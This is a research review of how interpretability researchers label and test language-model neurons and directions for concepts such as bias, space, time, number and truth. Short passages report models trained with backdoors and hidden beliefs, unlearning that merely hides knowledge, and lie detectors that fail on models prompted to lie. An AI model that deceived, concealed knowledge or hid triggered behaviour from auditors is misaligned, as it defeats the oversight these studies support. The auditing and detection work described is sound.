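Their clearest example of a difference between firing and contribution is the layer-28 neuron that adds "John" for both a password-cracking program and the author of a Gospel. Someone who read only those two prompts might file it under computing, under religion, or as polysemantic, although its output has the same effect in both. Its gate is open only when its activation is negative, so it adds its output vector with the sign reversed. A reading of the vector with its original sign would describe something the neuron hardly ever contributes.

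Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. This is partly because a neuron's output vector is fixed, so one pole can't add "John" on one token and "Paris" on another. It could still add a mixture of the two on both tokens, but such mixtures were rare in the samples.

The 1% figure doesn't conflict with older reports of polysemantic neurons, which were about what makes neurons fire. A neuron that fires on lipstick and wild boars would pass if it added one coherent thing in both cases. The 1% is a share of sampled cases, while Cammarata's 90% is a share of poles, so the two shouldn't be combined. Both depend on a judgement about which concepts are related.

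A catalogue therefore needs two columns, one for what each neuron fires on and one for what it adds. The second may be easier to fill in consistently, because Shone and Dunlap also found that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers. If a vector means "John" in layer 28, a neuron that adds nearly the same vector in layer 20 can probably be given the same entry.

### Using a neuron's output to steer

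In their second post, Shone and Dunlap describe a neuron as a steering vector that the context switches on. Researchers add steering vectors to the residual stream to change a model's behaviour. They usually compute these vectors from labelled examples, but every neuron already has one in its weights.

Neurons chosen by a Claude agent or a simple similarity search steered models about as well as trained methods did, but were usually worse than trained classifiers at detecting harmful text. One possible reason is that detection depends on when a neuron fires, which may be irregular, while steering depends only on the fixed vector the neuron adds.

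The steering result supports the labels as descriptions of what these neurons add. It is weaker evidence that the model uses the neurons in the same way, because the researchers decided when to add the vector and how much of it to add. A neuron's vector could work well for steering the model toward politeness even if the neuron almost never fires in conversations where politeness matters. Showing that the model itself uses the neuron for politeness would require changing the neuron's own activations in text where it normally fires.

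Shone and Dunlap also compared neurons before and after further training. They studied models that researchers had trained to have hidden behaviours, including backdoors, which appear only when the input contains a trigger. The neurons helped an auditor find these behaviours. This is a useful test of a catalogue because the auditor has to find something specific and can fail.

Another case study shows that a drop in accuracy can have more than one explanation. Shone and Dunlap tested "unlearning" methods, which train a model to forget dangerous knowledge, in this case about cybersecurity. Most of the methods appeared to hide the knowledge rather than remove it. Ablation may also leave knowledge in place. If ablating some neurons stops a model from answering questions about capital cities, those neurons may have stored the cities, or they may have helped the model read the question or retrieve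 an answer stored elsewhere.

### Choosing neurons by their effect

Researchers can also use the effect on the output to find neurons, rather than to test neurons that someone has already labelled. In *Social Bias Neurons in Multilingual Language Models* (November 2026), Gamboa, Feng and Lee compared this approach with selecting neurons by their firing. They studied seven kinds of bias, including gender, age and religion, in three models, using English, Chinese, German and Filipino.

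Their first method looks for neurons that fire mostly on one kind of biased sentence and rarely on the others or on ordinary text. The second uses sentences with a blank, such as "___ are always too sensitive about things", where the stereotyped answer is "Women" and the alternative is "Men". If $G$ is the probability of the first answer minus that of the second, a neuron with activation $a$ gets the score

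$$\frac{a}{m} \sum_{k=1}^{m} \left. \frac{\partial G}{\partial a} \right|_{\frac{k}{m}a}.$$

In other words, the researchers raise the activation from zero to its normal value in $m$ steps and add up the estimated changes in $G$. With enough steps, the total equals the change that ablating the neuron alone would cause, with the sign reversed.

They then set the chosen neurons to zero and gave the models a different test. Each question describes two people without enough information to answer it, so the right answer is "unknown". The bias score is

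$$s = (1 - \text{accuracy}) \times \left( 2 \times \frac{\text{stereotyped answers}}{\text{answers other than "unknown"}} - 1 \right).$$

A model that answers "unknown" 40% of the time, and picks the stereotyped person in 90% of its other answers, would score 0.6 × 0.8, or 0.48. The results were:

| Model | Intact | Neurons chosen by firing set to zero | Neurons chosen by effect set to zero |
|---|---|---|---|
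| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.47 | 0.38 | 0.07 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.60 | 0.59 | 0.47 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.39 | 0.37 | 0.29 |

Neurons chosen by their effect mattered more in all three models. The second method picks neurons whose removal should reduce bias on its own sentences, so a reduction there would have been unsurprising. The result is more convincing because the effect carried over to a test with a different format. The effect varied by language, with German scores falling the most in Llama and Gemma but the least in Olmo.

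The comparison is not entirely fair to selection by firing. That method took its unbiased text from Wikipedia and used short sentences about social groups as its biased text, so a neuron could be selected just for responding to opinions, informal language or any mention of old age. The second method used answers that differed in little besides the group, so some of its advantage may come from better data.

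A model that picked one of the three answers at random would have a bias score of zero, because it would choose the stereotyped person in half of its answers other than "unknown". The fall from 0.47 to 0.07 could therefore mean that Llama became fairer, or partly that it became confused. Questions that do contain the answer would help to separate the two, since a fairer model should still get them right.

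Kavuri, Shroff and Mishra (2025), in *NEAT*, wanted to select neurons by their effect with less computation. In GPT-2 Large, which has 184,320 MLP neurons, ablating each one separately on 2,000 example sentences would take about 369 million passes through the model. Instead, they averaged the model's final vectors over all the examples into one "concept vector", fed it to the model as an input, and ablated each neuron once. Each neuron's score was the total change in the log-probabilities of a list of words that represent the concept, ignoring whether each went up or down.

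Kavuri and colleagues used 2,000 hateful comments from Wikipedia as examples of the concept of hate. They set the ten highest-scoring neurons to zero and measured how well the model predicted the last word of a comment. They report that their method did better than most of the alternatives they tried.

This says little about whether the ten neurons are specific to hate. The test used ten of the same 2,000 comments, and the last word of a hateful comment may be as ordinary as "this" or "you". Neurons that help the model predict any word at all would do very well on such a test. The scoring has further problems:

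- Because it ignores the direction of the change, it treats a neuron that promotes hateful words like one that suppresses them.
- It sends the result of each ablation straight to the output, so it misses what a neuron does through later layers.
- An average of final vectors is an unusual input, and neurons may behave differently on it than on text.

Their method for gender stereotypes is better designed. For male stereotypes, they take a neuron's effect on words such as "father" and subtract its effect on words such as "mother", so a neuron that affects all words equally scores about zero. A similar subtraction would have improved the search for hate neurons. For instance, the researchers could have subtracted a neuron's effect on equally common words unrelated to hate.

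### When ablation changes nothing

A failed ablation doesn't prove that a label is wrong, because other neurons may do the same job. Suppose that a model answers "are" whenever its score for "are" exceeds its score for "is". Neurons A and B each add 3 to the difference, and everything else subtracts 1:

| Neurons ablated | Difference in score | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| none | 5 | are |
| A | 2 | are |
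| B | 2 | are |
| A and B | −1 | is |

A researcher who ablated one neuron at a time and looked only at the answer would conclude that neither neuron matters. Researchers should also measure scores or probabilities, because the difference in score would show the effect of each neuron.

Even the scores can understate A's effect if the rest of the model reacts to its removal. Without A, a neuron in a later layer may receive a different input and fire more strongly, recovering some of the 3 points. Normalisation can also contribute. It rescales the residual stream to a standard size, so removing one vector can make everything else in the stream relatively larger. To measure A's effect without these reactions, researchers can hold later neurons at their activations from the intact model, then repeat the test with those neurons free to respond. The difference between the two results measures the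 compensation.

Shone and Dunlap's work suggests that such redundancy is common, at least for facts. They found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, although those neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact. An entry that fails when tested alone may therefore deserve a second test as part of a group. The size of the group needs a limit, since ablating enough neurons will break any task. A group should count as support only if ablating it harms the category's tasks more than it harms other tasks, and more than ablating random groups of the same size does.

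A null result is most informative when researchers can show that the test could have detected an effect. They should confirm that the neuron fires on the test text and that the same procedure detects a unit with a known effect. If the margin of error is 6 points, a drop of 2 points could mean that the neuron does nothing or that it has a modest effect.

### When steering changes too much

Strong steering has the opposite problem, because it can produce striking results that are weak evidence of what a neuron normally does. Suppose the residual stream at some layer has a length of 50, and a neuron has an output vector of length 1 and a maximum activation of 6 on ordinary text. The neuron then normally adds a vector of length 6 at most. If a researcher raises the activation to 60, it adds a vector of length 60, which is longer than the rest of the stream. Later layers then receive input unlike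 any in training, and the model may just output whatever words the vector promotes.

This makes even very large steering experiments difficult to interpret. In 2026, the makers of an online library of AI personas pushed each of a model's 442,368 MLP neurons up and then down, one at a time, and asked the model "Who are you?" They sorted the replies into five preset classes: normal, a changed assistant, a persona, off-topic and incoherent. In 34,220 of the 884,736 replies, or 3.9%, the model claimed to be someone or something other than an AI. Another 35,074, or 4.0%, were off-topic.

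Covering every neuron avoids the usual selection of impressive cases, and readers can look up the individual replies. But the classes describe replies to a single question, so they are not categories of neurons. A neuron that makes the model claim to be a sailor when pushed might fire on ships, on old-fashioned grammar, or on nothing related to sailors. The classes also depend on what is normal for a model. One model in the library, talkie, usually answers as a person of its time, so for that model "normal" had to mean an ordinary person.

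Some personas may reflect the model more than the neuron. Training text contains many human speakers, so disrupting the model's usual answer may make it respond as one of them. The best control would be to push the model equally hard with random vectors. If those produced personas 3% of the time, about 26,500 of the 34,220 personas could come from disruption alone. Measuring how often the unmodified model produces personas would also help.

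A safer approach is to keep the activation within the range the neuron reaches on ordinary text, and to check that the model can still do unrelated tasks. Arora and colleagues stayed fairly close to this range by scaling neurons to between zero and twice their normal values. Even a familiar activation can be unusual in the wrong place, such as a strong signal for French during a calculation, so researchers should also steer in text where the neuron normally fires. Suppose a neuron fires on stories about ships, and setting it to activations found in those stories makes a sailor appear in the model's output. If the sailor fades as researchers lower the activation, there would be a good case for linking the neuron to sailors.

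## Checking the claims about number, space and time

Labelling a neuron can involve four claims: that it fires on the category, that it fires on little else, that the model uses it, and that it and similar neurons account for the behaviour. Researchers have published enough about number, space and time to check all four. For space and time, the best evidence is about whole layers, and there is much less about single neurons. For number, several studies connect particular neurons to the model's answers, but "number" means such different things in these studies that their neurons wouldn't belong in one category.

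### A map and a timeline in the activations

Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, looked for a map and a timeline inside Llama 2, a family of open models from Meta. They collected about 187,000 names and headlines, each with known coordinates or a known date, and ran them through the models. At each layer, they saved the residual stream at the last token and trained a linear probe to predict the latitude and longitude, or the date. They measured the fit by

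$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum (y - \hat{y})^2}{\sum (y - \bar{y})^2}$$

where $y$ is the true value, $\hat{y}$ the probe's prediction and $\bar{y}$ the average. A perfect probe scores 1, and one that always guesses the average scores 0. These are the results for the largest model, with 70 billion parameters:

| Data set | Entries | $R^2$ | Proximity error | Proximity error, block left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
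| places in the world | 39,585 | 0.911 | 0.071 | 0.164 (country) |
| places in the United States | 29,997 | 0.864 | 0.121 | 0.188 (state) |
| places in New York City | 19,838 | 0.359 | 0.262 | 0.433 (borough) |
| historical figures, by year of death | 37,539 | 0.835 | 0.115 | 0.119 (century) |
| songs, films and books, by release date | 31,321 | 0.885 | 0.105 | 0.122 (decade) |
| *New York Times* headlines, by date | 28,389 | 0.746 | 0.182 | 0.200 (year) |

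More flexible, nonlinear probes did little better, which suggests that the information lies along straight directions.

However, a probe can reach a high $R^2$ even if the model has no map. The model might have a separate direction for each country, such as "in France" or "in Norway". The probe could weight each direction by the latitude of the country's centre, which would place every town at roughly the right latitude. The model would then represent only which country a town is in, and the latitudes would come from the probe's training data.

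To test this, Gurnee and Tegmark left all the places in one country out of the probes' training data, then used the probes to predict where those places are. They did the same with states, boroughs and periods of time. The last two columns of the table give the proximity error, the share of entries whose predicted position is closer to the target's true position than the target's own predicted position is. Random predictions would score 0.5. For countries, the error more than doubled but stayed far below 0.5. The probes tended to place a left-out country in the right direction from the centre of the map but at the wrong distance. For dates, the error hardly changed.

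Gurnee and Tegmark call this weak evidence that the model has learned the features itself, because it could still have a hierarchy of regions that cross borders, such as "western Europe" or "the tropics". Similarly, overlapping periods could let a probe fill in a missing century from the ones on either side. The evidence for a map is weakest for New York, where the error on a left-out borough was close to that of random guessing.

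### Space and time neurons

A probe uses thousands of numbers at once, so its success doesn't show that any single neuron tracks place or date. Gurnee and Tegmark therefore searched for neurons whose input or output weights point in nearly the same direction as the probe's. They found several, and these neurons' weights separated places by location and works by date for every type of entry the researchers tried. One of these neurons, L19/N3610 in the smallest Llama 2 model, had a correlation of 0.77 with release date.

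Gurnee and Tegmark describe the probe as an approximate upper bound on how well the model represents space and time, and single neurons as a lower bound. The probe is trained on the correct answers and can combine every dimension of the residual stream, so it may do better than anything in the model. A neuron's weights were not fitted to those answers, but if the model spreads a feature over many neurons, as Gurnee and Tegmark expect, even the best neuron will have only part of the information.

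This is a lower bound on what the layer represents. It isn't a measure of how well the label "time" fits the neuron, for three reasons:

- All the test entries had a date or a location. The data can't show whether the neuron also fires on recipes or computer code, so nobody could calculate its precision from them.
- Llama 2 has gated neurons, and Gurnee and Tegmark compared locations and dates with the projection of the residual stream onto one weight vector, which is only part of what determines the activation.
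- A neuron that tracks dates isn't a detector of time. If its activation rises steadily from −3 for works of 1950 to +3 for works of 2020, its negative pole responds to old works and its positive pole to recent ones. Neither pole would have a high recall for "time", and the neuron might be silent on words such as "yesterday".

Appropriate labels for the two poles would be "older works" and "recent works", which are narrower than "time" and easier to test.

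### What happened when they changed the neurons

Gurnee and Tegmark also tested whether the model uses these neurons. They gave it sentences saying that a famous song, film or book "was written in 19" and fixed the activation of L19/N3610 at a range of values on every token. This changed the most likely next digit for all three works. They ran the same test on nine other neurons in the layer for comparison.

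They then set two space neurons and two time neurons to zero, one at a time, and listed the ten places in a sample of Wikipedia where each change most worsened the model's prediction. For one space neuron, the word to be predicted was "Europe" in five of the ten places, including a sentence that calls Mount Etna one of the tallest active volcanoes in Europe. In the worst case, the loss rose by 1.97, so the probability of "Europe" fell to about a seventh of its former value.

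The lists for the other neurons fit their labels less well. For the second space neuron, L20/N7573, all ten passages were about climate or temperature. Most needed a Köppen climate code, such as "Aw" for tropical savanna. "Climate" is at least as good a label as "space", because several of the passages had already described the climate as tropical, though a model could also work out the climate from the location.

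For L19/N3610, only two of the ten missing tokens were part of a date, and six were part of a song or album title. A release date might help the model recall a title, but a neuron for popular music could produce the same list. The sample included many articles about entertainment, so such titles were more likely to appear.

These results show that the neurons can affect relevant predictions. They don't show that the effect is specific to space or time, because a list of the ten worst cases leaves out the average effect and the effect on unrelated text. Gurnee and Tegmark call the neurons very strong evidence that the model uses spatial and temporal features. That seems too strong for three prompts and four lists, though the shift in the predicted decade is a good start. Gurnee and Tegmark say they only conjecture that these features are part of a larger model of the world.

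### Geography in word statistics

Researchers knew before 2023 that they could roughly estimate the relative positions of cities by counting how often their names occur together in ordinary text, because the names of nearby cities appear together more often than those of distant ones. In 2012, Max Louwerse and Nick Benesh did this for places in Middle-earth, using *The Lord of the Rings*. Gurnee and Tegmark reply that the earlier studies covered only a few hundred well-known cities and found fairly weak correlations.

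*Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (2026) makes the objection more precise. It proves that, for simple word embeddings, the statistics of the text determine the shape in which the model arranges times and places. For example, if months that are closer in the calendar appear together more often in the text, the months can end up on a circle. Historical dates form a curved line and places form a curved sheet, and linear probes can easily read dates and coordinates from these shapes. The paper finds that its predictions also hold for a range of larger models.

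This removes one reason for thinking that the model uses the map. If word statistics alone produce the map, a probe would find it even in a model that never uses it to answer a question about distance. The map is still real, and a neuron that tracks latitude does so wherever the model learned it.

A place's name can also reveal its location. About a quarter of the original entries in the world data named a state or province, as in "Dallas County, Iowa". Gurnee and Tegmark changed this to "Iowa's Dallas County" so that the last token wouldn't be the name of the state, but "Iowa" still came earlier in the input. In New York, a school's name may include a street or borough.

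Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, proposes measuring what such cues are worth. The floor is the $R^2$ that a predictor can reach from a chosen set of simple inputs, such as the spelling of a name. The ceiling is the best $R^2$ that anyone could reach from the full input. The probe's adjusted score is

$$U = \frac{R^2_{\text{probe}} - R^2_{\text{floor}}}{R^2_{\text{ceiling}} - R^2_{\text{floor}}}.$$

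If the ceiling is 0.9, a probe with an $R^2$ of 0.6 has an adjusted score of 0.63 when the floor is 0.1, but only 0.25 when the floor is 0.5. Garg compared four well-known probing claims, including the claim that models represent geography, with a floor computed from the input text alone. Some claims held, but the text largely explained others. In tests that left out whole regions, the probe did only slightly better than random guessing on New York boroughs it hadn't seen, so cues in the names could account for much of its score on the New York map. The world map has better support, because a probe that has seen no places in a country can't have learned that country's spellings.

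*World Modeling in Transformers* (2026) reports a much better city map, with an $R^2$ of 0.988 for the coordinates of street intersections in Manhattan. A randomly initialised model of the same design scored 0.534 without any training. The paper acknowledges that it doesn't show the model uses these coordinates. Its evidence that the model uses spatial information comes from another part of the model, which the paper calls a goal compass.

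### More than one kind of space

The clearest evidence that a model uses a representation of space concerns the arrangement of objects rather than geography. *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models* (2025) identified a three-dimensional subspace for relations such as "above" and "to the left of". Adding the direction for "above" to the residual stream had the intended effect on the model's answer in all 100 test cases. This supports a claim about that direction, but it isn't evidence about individual neurons or latitude.

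*From Human Cognition to Neural Activations* (2026) suggests that models don't use a single set of features even for this kind of space. It tested models on relations between objects, on orientation and on coordinates, and found little overlap between the features for the three kinds of task. Probes for some of these reached an $R^2$ of only 0.37 to 0.40, and the probes did much worse in the final layers. But replacing activations in the middle layers shifted the answers in the expected direction.

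Anyone building a catalogue should therefore separate at least geographical location from the arrangement of objects, and test each label on both. These newer studies mostly examine directions or whole layers, so they add little to the 2023 evidence about individual space and time neurons.

### Neurons that help with arithmetic

The evidence about single neurons is much stronger for arithmetic. Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, studied four models, mainly Llama 3 8B, on prompts such as "226 − 68 =". For each of the four operations, they ranked neurons by how much each affected the answer and looked at the top 200 in each of 16 middle and late layers, or 3,200 neurons per operation.

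Many of these neurons follow a simple rule. For example, L24/N12439 is highly active on subtractions whose answer is between 150 and 180, and it raises the scores of the numbers in that range. For "226 − 68 =", it raises the score of 158 along with those of its neighbours. Other neurons respond to a remainder, a pattern of digits or two equal numbers. Each adds a little to the right answer's score, and together they usually make it the highest. Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics".

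A program assigned neurons to rules. For a rule that applies to $k$ prompts, the program took the $k$ prompts on which the neuron was most active, or to which it contributed most, and accepted the rule if at least 60% of them fit. Because the rule also applies to $k$ prompts, this share is both the neuron's precision and its recall. The program found at least one rule for 91% of the neurons.

The 60% threshold is strict for some rules and lenient for others. A range of ten values covers about 3% of the possible first numbers, so a neuron unrelated to the range would score about 3%. The first number is even in half of all prompts, so an unrelated neuron would score about 50%, and one with a slight preference for even numbers could pass. The program could also try many rules, including 83 different remainders. The 91% would be more informative if the threshold depended on how common each rule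 is, or if the same program had also labelled neurons with shuffled activations.

The ablations are better evidence. Nikankin and colleagues set all the neurons for one rule to zero and tested the model on 100 prompts that fit the rule and 100 that didn't. Accuracy on the prompts that fit fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95%, which was a larger drop than on the others. They also chose neurons separately for each prompt, using only the rules that applied to it. Ablating these did far more damage than ablating the same number of neurons for rules that didn't apply. The comparison is demanding because both groups came from the neurons that matter most for arithmetic.

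Finally, they let only about 200 neurons in each of the later layers, roughly 1.5%, vary with the prompt and fixed the others at their average over all arithmetic prompts. The model still produced the right answers, so these neurons account for most of how it selects between possible answers. They may not account for why it answers with a number at all, since the averages could preserve that information.

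"Arithmetic" would still be a rather broad label. The top neurons for two operations overlapped by 54% on average, measured as intersection over union. For two sets of 3,200, that means about 2,240 shared neurons, so about 30% of the top neurons for one operation are not top neurons for the other.

### What the same neurons do in ordinary text

All of these tests used arithmetic prompts, so they can't show what else the neurons respond to. Arora and colleagues provide some evidence on this. They ran Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on 10,000 additions and searched for neurons whose effect on the answer depended on the answer's last digit. For every digit from 0 to 9, they found at least one neuron whose effect separated well between sums ending in that digit and other sums, and for some digits the separation was almost perfect.

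As a check, the researchers searched for neurons that track the remainder after division by other numbers. For 3, 7 and 9, which have no common factor with 10, no neuron did much better than chance. This shows that the search doesn't find a neuron for every property they look for.

They then looked up the automatic descriptions of these neurons, which other researchers had written from ordinary text. Most didn't mention the last digit:

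| Pole | Role in addition | Automatic description, shortened |
|---|---|---|
| L28/N10436− | sum ends in 7 | years such as 2017 or 1797, in texts about US presidents or history |
| L21/N10677− | sum ends in 1 | the word "and" before lists |
| L24/N8034+ | tens digit is 6 | history, especially Lyndon B. Johnson |

The top entry makes sense if the neuron helps to predict a final 7. The description suggests that it fires on "201" just before the "7" of "2017", and the model must produce the same output to complete a sum that ends in 7. Similarly, Johnson was president in the 1960s, so a neuron that promotes a 6 in the tens place could be useful in texts about him.

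Someone who read only the descriptions might file two of these poles under time or history and the other under grammar, while someone who saw only the addition problems would file all three under number. A label for what the neuron contributes, such as "numbers ending in 7", may cover both uses of the first pole, but researchers would have to test it by changing the neuron's activation in both texts about history and addition problems.

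### Numbers on a helix

Neurons that follow rules about digits and ranges may be parts of a more regular structure. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found that GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B represent a number $a$ approximately as

$$h_a = C\,\left[a,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_1},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_1},\ \ldots,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_4},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_4}\right]^{\mathsf T}$$

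where $h_a$ is the residual stream at the number's token, $C$ is a matrix of fitted weights, and the periods $T_1$ to $T_4$ are 2, 5, 10 and 100. The first term places the number on a line, and each sine and cosine pair places it on a circle. Moving along a line while going round a circle gives a helix.

They propose that the models add by rotating around these circles like the hands of a clock. For 38 + 45, the circle with period 10 places 38 at 288 degrees, because 8 is eight tenths of a full turn. Adding 180 degrees for the 5 gives 468, which is the same position as 108 degrees, or three tenths of a turn, so the sum ends in 3. On the circle with period 100, the two numbers are at 136.8 and 162 degrees, which add up to 298.8 degrees, the position of 83. Neighbouring numbers are only 3.6 degrees apart on this circle, so the shorter periods help to identify the exact answer.

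To test whether the models use the helix, Kantamneni and Tegmark ran a prompt with the wrong first number and replaced that number's activations with the helix fitted to the right one. In GPT-J, this raised the score of the right answer by 7.21. Inserting the full activations raised it by 8.34, and inserting only the nine directions along which the activations vary most raised it by 6.13. A helix fitted to the numbers in random order did not have this effect, and removing the helix did about as much harm as removing the number's whole vector.

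This is strong evidence that the models represent numbers as a helix when they add, and the results for subtraction were nearly as good. The helix did worse than the nine directions on integer division, on multiplication by 1.5 and on a simple equation, so the models may represent numbers in additional ways for those tasks.

### Why a periodic code is hard to label

A neuron that reads from the helix receives a mixture of waves. Suppose that its input is

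$$\cos\frac{2\pi a}{10} + \cos\frac{2\pi a}{100}$$

and that it fires when this is above 1. Of the numbers from 0 to 99, it fires on 0–2, 8–12, 19–21, 79–81, 88–92 and 98–99. That is 21 numbers, so its recall for the category "number" is 21%, and a catalogue that requires 50% would leave it out. Someone who saw that it fires strongly on 0, 10 and 90 might call it a neuron for round numbers, but it is silent on 50.

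Another neuron could receive the same waves in different proportions, or with their peaks shifted, and fire on a different set of numbers. Together, a few such neurons could identify every number exactly, even though none stands for a particular number or for numbers in general. A search for number neurons could therefore find very few in a layer that represents numbers well. A catalogue can instead list the helix as one entry for the whole layer, with its formula, the range of numbers and the tasks on which researchers tested it.

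Some heuristic neurons might also be responding to the peaks of waves. Kantamneni and Tegmark report that the helix can describe the inputs of individual neurons in GPT-J, one of the models Nikankin and colleagues had studied. The neuron for answers between 150 and 180 could be one of these. If it mainly follows a wave with period 100, it should also respond to answers between 50 and 80 and between 250 and 280, whereas a neuron that detects a range should not.

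The two papers disagree about whether the models follow an algorithm. This test would be useful for a catalogue either way, because it would show whether "answers between 150 and 180" is a complete description or covers only one of several peaks.

### Singular and plural neurons

Grammatical number has little to do with any of this. Arora and colleagues examined a circuit of 500 units for sentences such as "The secretaries near the cars", which the model should continue with *have* and not *has*. They read the automatic descriptions and the strongest passages for these neurons, and found several that seem to respond to singular or plural forms:

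| Neuron | What the strongest passages show |
|---|---|
| L17/N4140 | positive pole: plural nouns in several languages, including acronyms such as "EVs" |
| L19/N12056 | negative pole: plural subjects in English, such as *they*; positive pole, less clearly: Spanish and Portuguese plural forms of "can" |
| L30/N11158 | positive pole: English *it*; negative pole: various Russian nouns and pronouns |

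The neurons that matter at "secretaries" and "near" are mostly in the middle layers and respond to the number of the noun. The neurons that matter at "cars", just before the verb, are mostly in the last layers and seem to prepare a singular or plural verb. "Plural noun" and "plural verb comes next" should therefore be separate labels, even though both kinds of neuron matter in the same sentence.

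The neuron for plural nouns is a good candidate for a catalogue because it works across languages. Its automatic description, however, begins with "words indicating qualities or categories", which doesn't mention plurals. Arora and colleagues recognised the pattern by reading the passages but give no precision or recall for it. A test on new text should include words that end in *-s* but aren't plural, such as *is* and *bus*, and plurals without an *-s*, such as *children*.

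There is strong evidence that the model uses the neurons in this kind of circuit as a group, since about 200 of them were enough for nearly normal verb agreement. But some of these neurons have descriptions with no obvious connection to grammar, such as one for the words "mass" and "ability". Keeping only the neurons with a suitable label would make the list tidier, but the remaining neurons might no longer account for the model's choice of verb.

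The table gives the state of the evidence for each claim, with number split into the three things that researchers have studied under that name:

| Category | Fires on it | Fires on little else | Model uses it | Accounts for the behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Space: location | indirect evidence, from neuron weights | not tested; all entries were places | some evidence, from the worst cases after ablation | not shown |
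| Time: dates | indirect evidence, from neuron weights | not tested; all entries had dates | some evidence: one neuron shifts the predicted decade | not shown |
| Number: arithmetic rules | yes, on arithmetic prompts | doubtful; similar neurons fire on years and other text | yes, from targeted ablations | largely, for choosing the answer |
| Number: size of a number | yes for the helix; single neurons have only part of it | not shown for single neurons | yes for the helix, in addition | largely for addition, less for some other tasks |
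| Number: singular and plural | yes, from reading the strongest passages | not measured | yes, as a group | yes, in four sentence templates |

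## Checking the claims about truth and relation

Truth and relations don't have their own tokens in a text, as numbers and dates do. Truth belongs to whole statements, and a relation such as "capital of" holds between two things. Researchers looking for neurons for these categories therefore have to label whole statements or questions, which makes accidental cues more likely to affect the results.

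### What a truth unit might track

True statements tend to be widely believed, to use familiar wording, and to be things that the model is confident about. A unit that tracks any of these properties would look like a truth unit on ordinary examples. A good test therefore needs examples on which they differ from truth:

| What the unit might track | An example that separates it from truth |
|---|---|
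| common opinion | "Bats are blind" is false, but many people believe it |
| familiar wording | "Paris is not in Australia" is true, but people rarely write it |
| the model's confidence | the model gives a wrong answer with a high probability |
| a speaker's beliefs | a character who thinks the Earth is flat says that it is flat |

*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) describes the "truth" that earlier researchers found in models as consistency with most of the examples in the training data. A unit for this kind of truth would wrongly mark "Bats are blind" as true if most of the training examples presented it as true. The paper also reports that, with enough training, models acquire a more abstract truth dimension that doesn't depend on vocabulary, but that it emerges more slowly.

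Evidence that a unit concerns the truth of statements the model reads is not evidence that it concerns the truth of answers the model is about to give. Most work on truth directions is about statements in the input, while the main study of truth neurons is about the model's answers.

### Truth directions and negation

A truth direction is a direction in a model's activations along which a probe can separate true statements from false ones. In *The Geometry of Truth* (2023), Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark used visualisations, probes and interventions to argue that large enough models represent the truth of statements in this way. The directions they found worked across several topics and sentence structures.

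Around the same time, Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann, in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, tested truth probes built by Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell. The probes failed on negated versions of the statements. The failure is serious because anyone who knows whether Paris is in France also knows whether "Paris is not in France" is true.

In 2024, Lennart Bürger and colleagues proposed an explanation. Leaving out everything unrelated to truth, they describe a statement's activations with two directions, roughly as

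$$h \approx \tau\, t_G + \tau p\, t_P$$

where $\tau$ is 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and $p$ is 1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. The direction $t_G$ tracks truth in both kinds of sentence, while $t_P$ reverses under negation. A probe trained only on affirmative statements can't tell the two apart and learns roughly their sum. If the directions are perpendicular, its output on a negated statement is proportional to

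$$\tau\left(|t_G|^2 - |t_P|^2\right),$$

so it gives the right answer when $t_G$ is longer and the opposite answer when $t_P$ is longer.

A direction that represents whether two names belong together would behave exactly like $t_P$. Paris and France belong together in both "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France", but only the first is true. The probe could therefore be detecting a familiar pair of names.

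Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, measured both directions in every layer of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. In layer 7, $t_P$ accounted for about 38% of the variation related to truth and $t_G$ for only about 10%. The two were about equal in layer 12, the layer Bürger and colleagues studied, and $t_G$ was dominant by the middle of the model. As the formula predicts, probes trained on affirmative statements in layers 4 to 10 gave almost perfectly reversed answers on negated ones, while probes from the middle layers worked on both. Someone who labelled an early layer using only affirmative statements would probably label the wrong direction as truth.

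### New tasks, larger models and other speakers

Poulis and colleagues also tested whether a probe trained on one task works on others. They measured this with AUC, where guessing gets 0.5 and a perfect probe gets 1. In layer 25, a probe trained on equations such as "37 + 15 = 52" averaged 0.96 on simple statements about cities. This is good evidence that the probe detects something more general than familiar pairs of names.

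The directions worked less well when the model had to keep track of intermediate results. A probe trained on statements about how many of two cities are in a country scored 0.57 on statements about five cities. A probe trained on the five-city statements scored 0.82, so the information was there, but in a different direction. Probes trained on equations with two operations scored below 0.65 on equations with three.

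When the researchers put "Is the following correct?" before simple statements about cities, the truth direction became nearly perpendicular to the one found without the question. They note that their harder statements were also longer, that they didn't compare the probes with the models' own answers, and that all four models had 9 billion parameters or fewer.

Larger models may do better. In *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025), Yuntai Bao and colleagues suspected that failures on negation depended more on the model than on the probe. They tested a series of models up to Llama 3.1 70B. According to Poulis and colleagues, Bao's team found that truth directions carried over well to simple logical changes but less well to general question-answering data.

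*Did you lie?* (Cooney, 2026) tested four lie detectors on 31 models with 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters. When a prompt led the models to lie, all four detectors worked better on more capable models. But the three that relied on activations or output probabilities did much worse on 13 models trained to hold hidden beliefs. The fourth, which read the models' written reasoning, reached an accuracy of 0.82, partly because Cooney had used such reasoning to verify the beliefs. Cooney concludes that current detectors can't support high-confidence claims about what models believe.

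von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, had three models play characters whose beliefs contradict reality, such as a conspiracy theorist. They collected 8,916 responses and tested eight probes from earlier work. Many failed, particularly when the true and false answers came from the same character. If a probe does well only when the truthful and untruthful answers come from different speakers, it may be detecting the speaker. The researchers recommend training data in which truth doesn't go together with other concepts.

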